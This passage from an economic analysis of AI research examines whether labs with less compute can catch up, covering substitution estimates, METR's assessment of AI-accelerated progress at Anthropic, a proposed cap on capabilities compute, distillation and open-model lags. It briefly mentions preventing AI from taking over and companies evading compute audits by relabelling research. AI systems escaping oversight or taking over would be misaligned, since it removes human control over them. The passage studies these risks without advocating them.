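
where $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of compute.

One estimate of how easily labor can replace compute uses 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by far more than the change in prices. This gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58. If compute and labor have equal weights, a lab with a tenth of the compute would need only 2.5 times the labor to keep up.

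But companies may have bought more compute because their experiments had to grow along with their final runs. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford,

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}.$$

The factor $x$ plays the same role as the 100 in Davidson's formula, and is larger if smaller tests are informative. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because the frontier grew more quickly than chips got cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so the result is effectively zero, which means researchers can't replace near-frontier experiments at all.

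This estimate is much weaker than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is then the same throughout the data, since

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{training}}/3}{K_{\text{training}}} = \frac{x}{3}.$$

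Suppose wages rise relative to the price of compute while the size of final runs stays the same. A company that can replace labor with experiments would run more experiments, hire fewer people, or both. The statistical model controls for training compute, and research compute is always a third of that, so the model does not capture any increase in experiments. The estimate reflects only changes in headcount, which pushes it towards zero. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this version "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

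Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies spend 33 cents on other research compute for each dollar of final runs, but Denain and Wu found $3.40 to $9.40 in spending data. The two studies may define training differently. Changes in the ratio over time would bias the elasticity, but an error in the average ratio or a fixed difference between companies would not. Denain and Wu couldn't measure changes over time because they had only one spending period for each company. But a ratio that varies this much between companies is unlikely to have stayed the same within each company for a decade.

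The same assumption undermines an argument against the higher estimate. Whitfill and Wu argue that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute shouldn't change the elasticity, yet doing so lowered it from 2.58 to −0.10. But research compute in their data is training compute divided by three, so the control removes most of the variation the model is meant to explain.

Both versions have other problems. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, many of the wage figures come from job postings, and four companies is a very small sample. When their research is going well, companies also tend to raise pay and buy chips at the same time, so prices aren't the only reason the mix of inputs changes.

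Leading labs' compute has grown much faster than their staff, which also counts against a very low elasticity for raw compute. If labs needed the two in fixed proportions, they would by now have far more chips than their researchers could use, and buying more would be pointless. This argument doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments, because their number has probably changed much less.

Even an elasticity of zero for near-frontier experiments has limited implications for compute-poor labs, because the formula divides a company's research compute by its own training compute. A lab can therefore run about as many of these experiments as a rival with much more compute, as Z.ai can compared with OpenAI, and fall behind only in finding methods that need tests near the industry's frontier.

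### What AI researchers expect

In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered a hypothetical sudden increase in labor. Each employee would have 30 AI copies with the same skills, and each copy would think 30 times as fast, for a total of 900 times the labor. Extra chips would run the copies, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing as before, so any speedup would come from labor alone.

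Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog. They still thought abundant labor could get more out of the same chips. The copies could monitor every run and stop unpromising ones early, fix subtle bugs, and choose more informative experiments. They could also produce better synthetic data and work on tasks that need little compute, such as fine-tuning models or writing the prompts and software around them.

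The table shows how much faster the researchers thought overall progress would be, along with their estimates for four ways to save time on experiments. The last column refers to whole projects.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better experiment design | Smaller experiments where possible | Better use of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3× | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.2× |
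| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs | About the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× |
| 4 | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | 2–5× | Very large | Little |
| 5 | 3–10× | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 1.05× |

Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times faster, although the first researcher expected only 1.5 times faster over the first three years. The estimates vary widely mostly because the researchers disagree about how wasteful current experiments are. One said that nearly optimal experiment design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do." Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better ones could help a lot.

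This disagreement affects whether a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute can make up the difference. If the four savings are independent and saving time saves compute to the same extent, the first researcher's estimates multiply to only 1.9×, far short of the tenfold saving the lab needs. Even the third's lowest estimates multiply to 400×. Both totals are probably too high, because the savings overlap. The rival's researchers can also remove bugs and design better experiments, so these methods narrow the gap only if the lab with less compute uses them better.

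The researchers doubted that small experiments could always replace large ones. One of them noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made GPT-3 and GPT-4 more useful, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Extra labor would help small experiments most, because writing the code often takes longer than running them. It would help large runs less, since researchers usually fix bugs at smaller scales first.

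Under Greenblatt's formula, 900 times the labor would make progress 42 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.83 and equal weights, progress would be about 10 times as fast, and with an elasticity of zero it wouldn't change. The interviews therefore fit an elasticity somewhat below 1 better than either extreme. But Greenblatt's formula covers only algorithms, while the researchers estimated overall AI progress, which also depends on larger training runs that the extra labor wouldn't provide.

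The sample was small and biased. The interviewers knew all five interviewees professionally, and Forethought thinks they mainly represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also took place in March 2024, when AI agents could do little research by themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026, a milder version of the imaginary experiment was under way at Anthropic, where AI did much of the researchers' coding and some of their research. METR examined how much this sped up the company's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

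METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The lowest of these figures equals the top of Greenblatt's forecast for the year, which was 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

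The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The lower ratio could mean that the index scores for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

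METR estimated that AI caused 80% of this acceleration, but called the estimate very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Anthropic said it made its redactions to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would be the best evidence on whether labor can replace compute.

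If AI did double Anthropic's progress, it must have increased research labor by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much. Capabilities depend on algorithms and training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times as fast. With equal weights on labor and compute and an elasticity of 1, labor must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the increase might be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

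Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this increase that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, after allowing for the fact that coding is only part of research. His estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

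An elasticity of 0.83 would also fit Cotra's argument. Algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast would then require 4.5 to 12 times the labor, which is still close to what the staff report. An elasticity of 0.5 would not fit, because even unlimited labor could only double the pace. So if research compute grew no faster than before, Anthropic's experience is good evidence that researchers can replace a fair amount of compute.

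### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli thinks research compute probably did grow faster, so he reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%. He attributes 36% to research compute and the remaining 20% to other causes. His calculation assumes a constant price for extra compute. Under that assumption, if AI makes researchers ten times as productive, the company's best response is to increase research compute tenfold too.

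A company can keep its training runs the same size and still run many more experiments, so METR's statement about training compute doesn't answer the objection. Staff comments suggest that this happened. One researcher told METR that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another described running many more experiments at once.

The result depends on how expensive extra compute is. Anthropic must buy more chips or take them from customers and training, so the price of each additional chip may rise. Suppose it rises in proportion to $C^{\varepsilon}$. The company's best choice is then to increase compute by less than labor, and labor's share of their combined effect becomes

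$$\frac{0.55+\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

If the price is constant, $\varepsilon$ is zero and labor's share is 55%. The share reaches 80% only if the price rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute. According to Barlark, Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic might have been slow to move chips to research. In that case, labor's share would be 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

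A more serious problem is that Anthropic's compute was already growing quickly before October 2025. METR compares recent progress with the slower earlier rate, which already reflects that growth, so the same growth can't explain why progress sped up. Compute could explain the speedup only if research compute grew faster than its earlier trend, and the company's total spending doesn't show whether it did. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway through.

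Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra research compute, so METR could reasonably count the effects of that compute as part of AI's contribution. But a lab short of compute needs to know what would happen if it gained the labor and couldn't add chips. By Greenblatt's formula, its algorithms would improve 3.5 times as fast with ten times the labor, and ten times as fast if its compute also grew tenfold.

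### When labor also needs chips

As AI does more of the research, labor itself depends on compute. Whitfill and Wu describe total labor in a lab with fully capable AI researchers as

$$L = H + \frac{A\,K_{\text{inference}}}{c},$$

where $H$ is human labor, $K_{\text{inference}}$ is the compute used to run AI researchers, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $c$ is the compute needed for one AI researcher. A lab with more chips can run more of these researchers as well as more experiments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this makes the American lead in compute over China, which he puts at about nine to one, increasingly valuable.

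In the extreme case where AI does all the research, a high elasticity no longer helps a compute-poor lab. A lab with a tenth of its rival's chips, equally good algorithms, and the same split of chips between AI labor and experiments has a tenth of the labor and a tenth of the experiment compute. In the production function above, its research effort is then also a tenth of its rival's, whether $\sigma$ is zero or 2.58. Excellent human researchers can still make a difference as long as they do part of the work better than AI, such as deciding which problems to pursue.

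### A cap on capabilities research

Because both inputs depend on chips, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI development by changing how companies use their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they call for companies to disclose their compute use, for independent auditors to check the figures, and for companies then to move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI research, producing better systems that improve it even faster.

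Their definition of capabilities research includes experiments, training more capable models, generating data and running AI researchers. The year of delay is therefore an estimate of what compute contributes across all these uses, of which experiments are only one.

In their illustrative example, capabilities research uses 64% of a company's compute before any cap. Capping it at 15% would cut the compute for this research by just over three quarters. A very simple calculation treats the delay as the time the capped amount takes to grow back to the old level. That is about one year if the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, and about two years if it doubles each year. The calculation ignores any attempt by researchers to make better use of the remaining chips, which would shorten the delay.

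How much researchers could make up for a cut in compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. If labor stayed the same, the cut would reduce the pace of algorithmic progress to about 52% of its previous level by Greenblatt's formula, and to 23% if compute and labor had to be used in fixed proportions. If AI did all the research and the compute it ran on fell by the same proportion, the pace would fall to 23% under either assumption. Final training runs would also shrink, which would slow capability gains further even if the discovery of new methods slowed only a little.

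The estimate also holds only if companies obey the cap. They could benefit from compute that doesn't count towards the limit by training on conversations with customers or describing capabilities research as safety work. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen accept that the basic checks aren't robust enough if companies try to evade them, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. With a cap of 15%, an error of 6 percentage points would let a company use 40% more compute than allowed.

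A one-time cut has a different effect from slower growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, so the delay gets longer every year. Larsen and Dean's cap would instead cut compute for capabilities research once, after which it would grow again with the company's total. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that year to put a more lasting policy in place.

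## Whether an advantage in experiments grows or fades

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that more compute means more experiments, which lead to more algorithmic improvements, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead." This could mean that a lab with more chips also ends up with better algorithms, and that the two advantages multiply. It could also mean that the lead keeps growing. A simple model of two labs shows that the advantages can multiply without the lead growing forever.

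### Two labs that never learn from each other

Let $A$ be the quality of a lab's algorithms, measured by how far they stretch a given amount of compute. Let $F$ be its research input, which combines labor and experiment compute. The algorithms improve at the rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}F,$$

where $\theta$ sets the overall speed. A positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find, so the same research produces a smaller percentage improvement as $A$ rises. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a slightly more general version of this equation, with experiment compute as the only input.

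If $F$ grows at a constant rate $g$, the quality of the algorithms approaches

$$A = \left(\frac{\beta\theta F}{g}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the long run, $A$ therefore depends only on the current research input. Suppose a rich lab always has $k$ times the input of a poor one. The poor lab will have the rich lab's present algorithms once its own input has grown by a factor of $k$, which takes

$$\tau = \frac{\ln k}{g}$$

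years. Both $\theta$ and $\beta$ have dropped out. With ten times the compute and equal labor, Greenblatt's formula gives $k = 2.8$. If both labs double their inputs every year, $g$ is 0.69 and the lag is $1.03/0.69 = 1.5$ years, or about 18 months. A decade later it is still 18 months.

| Rich lab's advantage in research input | Lag if inputs grow 1.5× a year | Lag if inputs grow 2× a year | Lag if inputs grow 4× a year |
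|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 2.8× | 30 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| 10× | 68 months | 40 months | 20 months |

A boom in research spending shortens the poorer lab's lag if every lab takes part, because that lab reaches any given level of input sooner.

An eighteen-month lead can still be a large advantage. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, that lead makes the rich lab's algorithms about 14 times as efficient as the poor lab's. If the rich lab also has ten times the chips, it has about 140 times the effective compute. Anthropic is right in this sense, but the ratio stays at about 140 rather than growing over time.

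The lag takes time to reach its final length. Suppose two equal labs double their inputs every year, and one suddenly gets 2.8 times as much input as the other. The other lab is 11 months behind after one year, 15 after two and 16 after three. A lag that grows for two or three years could therefore be compounding or only approaching its final length. If inputs grow fourfold a year, the lag approaches its final length twice as fast.

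### What would make the lag grow

The lag is constant only if the ratio of inputs is constant. In the 18-month example, every doubling of the compute ratio adds about five months. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. In April 2026, Ho guessed, with little confidence, that the overall compute gap between Chinese and American labs hadn't changed much.

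Revenue could widen the ratio, because a lab with a better model attracts more customers, whose payments buy more chips. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the long-term contest between open and closed models as "more of an economics question rather than an ability one." It adds that closed labs may be able to train directly on feedback from their users, which would give the most popular model another advantage. Investors weaken this effect when they pay for a follower's chips before the follower has any revenue, as they have done for SSI.

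Better AI could also do more of the research. Suppose a lab's research input rises with the quality of its own algorithms, in proportion to $A^{\varphi}$. The growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\varphi-\beta}F,$$

where $F$ now covers only chips and people. If $\varphi$ is smaller than $\beta$, the lag still settles at $\ln k/g$, although the leader's algorithms are ahead by a larger factor. If $\varphi$ is larger than $\beta$, each improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down, and the leader pulls away without limit.

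Nobody knows which case applies. If AI did all the labor and the amount of labor grew in proportion to $A$, Greenblatt's formula would make $\varphi$ equal to 0.55. In the basic model, algorithms improve at the rate $g/\beta$, so past progress gives an estimate of $\beta$. Published estimates of that progress include both sixfold and threefold improvement per year. If inputs doubled each year, the sixfold rate implies that $\beta$ was 0.39 and the leader would pull away, while the threefold rate implies that $\beta$ was 0.63 and the lag would settle. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves labor out of its main model, which rules out runaway progress by assumption.

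Leading labs already use AI for research on a scale that poorer labs would struggle to match. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the 10% of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of internal coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day per researcher at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, 100 researchers would use $175 million in a year of 250 working days, most of what Z.ai spent on all its research compute in the year to June 2025. A follower can rent a leader's public models, but not its internal ones. In April, Ho thought the gains from using AI in research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that they might soon widen the gap between labs even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

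### Adding spillovers

Real labs do learn from each other. Suppose the follower copies from the leader as well as doing its own research, and that the further behind it is, the more it finds to copy. Let $\delta$ be the speed of copying, defined so that a follower with no research of its own would stay $1/\delta$ years behind. Once the lag has settled, the follower improves as fast as the leader. Its own research supplies a share $e^{g\tau}/k$ of that improvement and copying supplies $\delta\tau$, so

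$$\frac{e^{g\tau}}{k} + \delta\tau = 1.$$

The table gives the solutions when inputs double each year.

| Lag from copying alone | Lag with $k = 2.8$ | Lag with $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | 18 months | 40 months |
| 24 months | 9 months | 17 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 5 months |

In this model, the follower's lag can't exceed $1/\delta$, however large the leader's advantage in research. Secrecy therefore matters as much as chips, because a leader whose discoveries reach its rival quickly gets little from a tenfold advantage in experiments. The model covers only algorithms; a follower that copied everything instantly would still have a smaller final training run.

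At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said that once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams are confident they can basically figure it out "within a few months or some period of time" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). He was less confident about unsolved problems, such as long-term memory, because Chinese researchers prefer safer projects. If he is right, China's leading labs have a high $\delta$ but would remain followers even with more chips.

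### Ho's three routes for a compute-poor lab

In his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho asked whether a lab could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. It could invent better methods than its rivals, replicate theirs, or train on the outputs of their models. Only invention could put it ahead, though catching up by the other two means would make that easier. Each approach narrows the gap only if it benefits the lab with less compute more than the leaders. If both adopt a method that doubles their efficiency, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

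Ho thinks invention favors rich labs because they can run more experiments, probably have the best researchers, and gain more from scale-dependent methods.

Ho finds more evidence for replication. When DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a breakthrough program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew its design only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Ho estimates that it took roughly half the compute to train. Ho also heard by word of mouth that after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the approach. Knowing that something is possible may be a large part of the benefit, since a lab can then put all its effort into one method.

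Ho still doubts that replication can offset a tenfold gap. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. He cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. That benefit is real but hardly enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, although Ho admits that the measures aren't directly comparable. Rich labs also copy poor ones, especially those that publish their models and methods. The Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied still spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs.

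Distillation is the most promising of the three. Strictly defined, it trains a small model on the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Rivals usually see only the larger model's finished text, but training on that can also be very effective. DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from its R1 model. Ho compares their scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

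| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training set had about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass through it with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, which would cost $1,700 at Denain and Wu's mid-range prices. Ho estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed severalfold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. Because these estimates differ so much, he is wary of relying on any single benchmark. He tentatively concludes that the saving could be severalfold across a wider range of abilities.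 One of his examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its recipe.

A rival's outputs are also cheap to collect. If each of 10 million exchanges with Claude had about 10,000 tokens, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. In October 2026, output from Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20 per million tokens, twice the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At Claude's price, the 100 billion tokens would cost at most $2 million. By comparison, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined.

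But distillation has limits. The scores in the table fall quickly as the models get smaller, and a distilled model may do well on popular benchmarks without being as useful in general. A leader can refuse to sell access to its best model. Strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, and a follower would still have to pay for that training and build its environments.

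American companies made distillation harder in 2026, which provided a rough test of how much Chinese labs depend on it. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how Chinese companies then released only small, fast models for about two months, which many people took as proof that they had relied on copying. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the gap between the best open and closed models on one index from 12 points to 3. Moonshot had already credited its own architecture and optimizer for the previous version, K3. Progress therefore continued despite the new defenses, but K3.1 Pro may still have benefited from distillation, because Moonshot could have used data from before the defenses or found ways around them.

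Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it, and that a compute-poor lab probably can't compete at the frontier even if it uses all three routes. He thinks another breakthrough like reasoning models could change that, and he calls his evidence "pretty limited".

### Scher's estimate of catch-up progress

Other evidence suggests that followers benefit from very fast progress. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated how quickly the training compute needed for an existing capability falls. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of benchmarks. For each score, he recorded the smallest amount of training compute that had reached it so far, and fitted a line to its decline over time.

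The median of these lines gave a 16-fold fall each year, and an average with weights Scher chose himself gave about 60-fold. His best guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The table shows how long a lab with a tenth of the compute would need to match an existing model under different rates of decline.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to make up a tenfold gap |
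|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months |
| 16× | 10 months |
| 20× | 9 months |
| 60× | 7 months |

Scher's estimate includes distillation and anything else a follower learns from existing models, so it measures how fast others can catch up, not how fast a leader's own algorithms improve. The two rates could be very different, because a leader can't distill a model that doesn't exist yet.

The main criticism of the estimate is that its results vary too much to trust. Depending on the score, the yearly fall ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. One critic blamed inefficient models such as Grok 3, because a model that wastes compute makes the next one look like a breakthrough. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average dropped only from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main cause but still thought the method exaggerated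 progress. Newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks, he argued, and many reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which the training figures don't include. He did agree that threefold was too low.

In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index after training with $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher then predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and the critic predicted $3 \times 10^{23}$. The date has passed, but the index has changed, so scoring the forecasts would require running the old tests on new models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than DeepSeek's, scored only 55 on the version in use in October 2026.

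### The gaps between public models

Most measurements of the gap between labs compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies with less compute than the American leaders, so the comparison is a rough guide to how such companies perform. It is imprecise because companies with plenty of chips can release open-weight models too.

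In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each major open-weight model with the first public closed model that had scored at least as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a single measurement depends partly on its date. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

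The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists earlier comparisons, including one on understanding photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

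| Date | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General | 3 months | Raschka |

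The general gap hasn't clearly grown since 2025, and all these lags are far shorter than the 18-month lag between two isolated labs. In the model with spillovers, a three-month lag would mean that copying is very fast. But the gap between released models could overstate or understate the gap in algorithms.

Public models may not show how far ahead the leaders are. In November 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored well above its best public one. Raschka notes that labs may have privately reached the matching scores earlier. Some followers also keep their best models private. Ho says Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps the strongest closed.

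The choice of benchmark can double the measured gap. *How far behind are open models?* found across 17 benchmarks that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Labs can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and followers may have more reason to do so. Results also differ between public indexes. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1, but on the index Willison cites, Kimi scored 55, ahead of Fable at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

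Old benchmarks also stop distinguishing good models from better ones, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, compares models using tests from the same period as the models. On its measure, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models didn't close that gap until July 2024. DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o that December, scoring 94.1 against 95.5.

Differences in training compute also complicate the comparison. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold gap in training compute puts the follower about 15 months behind when the leader's runs stay the same size, or 9 months when they grow fourfold a year. A three-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 1.6 to 2.2 times. The follower's final runs may be closer in size to the leader's than the companies' total budgets suggest, which is plausible if most Claude models took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP.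 Distillation may also have shortened the lag. If it cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of five, a tenfold gap shrinks to twofold. The released models are not enough to determine which explanation is right, or how many of the follower's methods were its own.

A short lag may also be weak evidence of a lab's ability to make its own discoveries. A lab that trains on a rival's outputs can match the rival's scores without knowing how the rival achieved them, and could fall behind quickly if the rival cut off access.

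Raschka's figures also show that chips alone don't bring an open model close to the frontier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release, nearly three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon makes its own AI chips and has far more resources than Moonshot, Kimi's developer. The order of the leading closed labs also changes. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February, while Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score. If small leads grew quickly by themselves, Google should have found it harder to catch up.

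### Forecasts of a widening lead

Some forecasts are old enough to check. In January 2025, Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 only because reinforcement learning was new and still needed little compute. Several companies could produce good reasoning models at the time, but Amodei wrote that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. He is Anthropic's chief executive and was arguing for stricter limits on chip sales to China.

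This forecast was wrong, at least for public models. Almost two years later, several Chinese companies still release strong reasoning models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release than R1 had been. *How far behind are open models?* provides the best defense of Amodei. It found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, so by that measure R1 did appear at an unusually favorable moment.

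Amodei's prediction about chips was more accurate. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H100, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. He expected the gap to "grow greatly" with the next clusters. By Ho's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, though the comparison is loose because neither company is DeepSeek. If the typical compute ratio rose from 2.5 to 10, the lag between isolated labs should eventually grow by about 11 months. The lag between public models hasn't grown by anything close to that. Either spillovers and distillation offset the larger compute advantage, or its effects haven't appeared yet.

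People who expected the gap to close have done no better. In *Prediction*, Dborin, whose company Doubleword published the forecast, extended the trend of a shrinking gap to zero and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. In April 2026, Ho thought the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. That forecast has held up so far, but only eight months have passed.

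Tang Jie's remark that the gap may be widening is harder to check. According to ChinaTalk, he told the Beijing summit that success with open models had made Chinese developers feel better than they should, because most American models are closed. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported similar warnings from Alibaba and Tencent. Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months to four in early 2026, but Raschka's December figure is back at three. If Tang was thinking of models that American labs hadn't released, public scores can't show whether he was right.

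The most important forecasts are still unresolved. Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably exist in 2026 or 2027. He said that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have this AI, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

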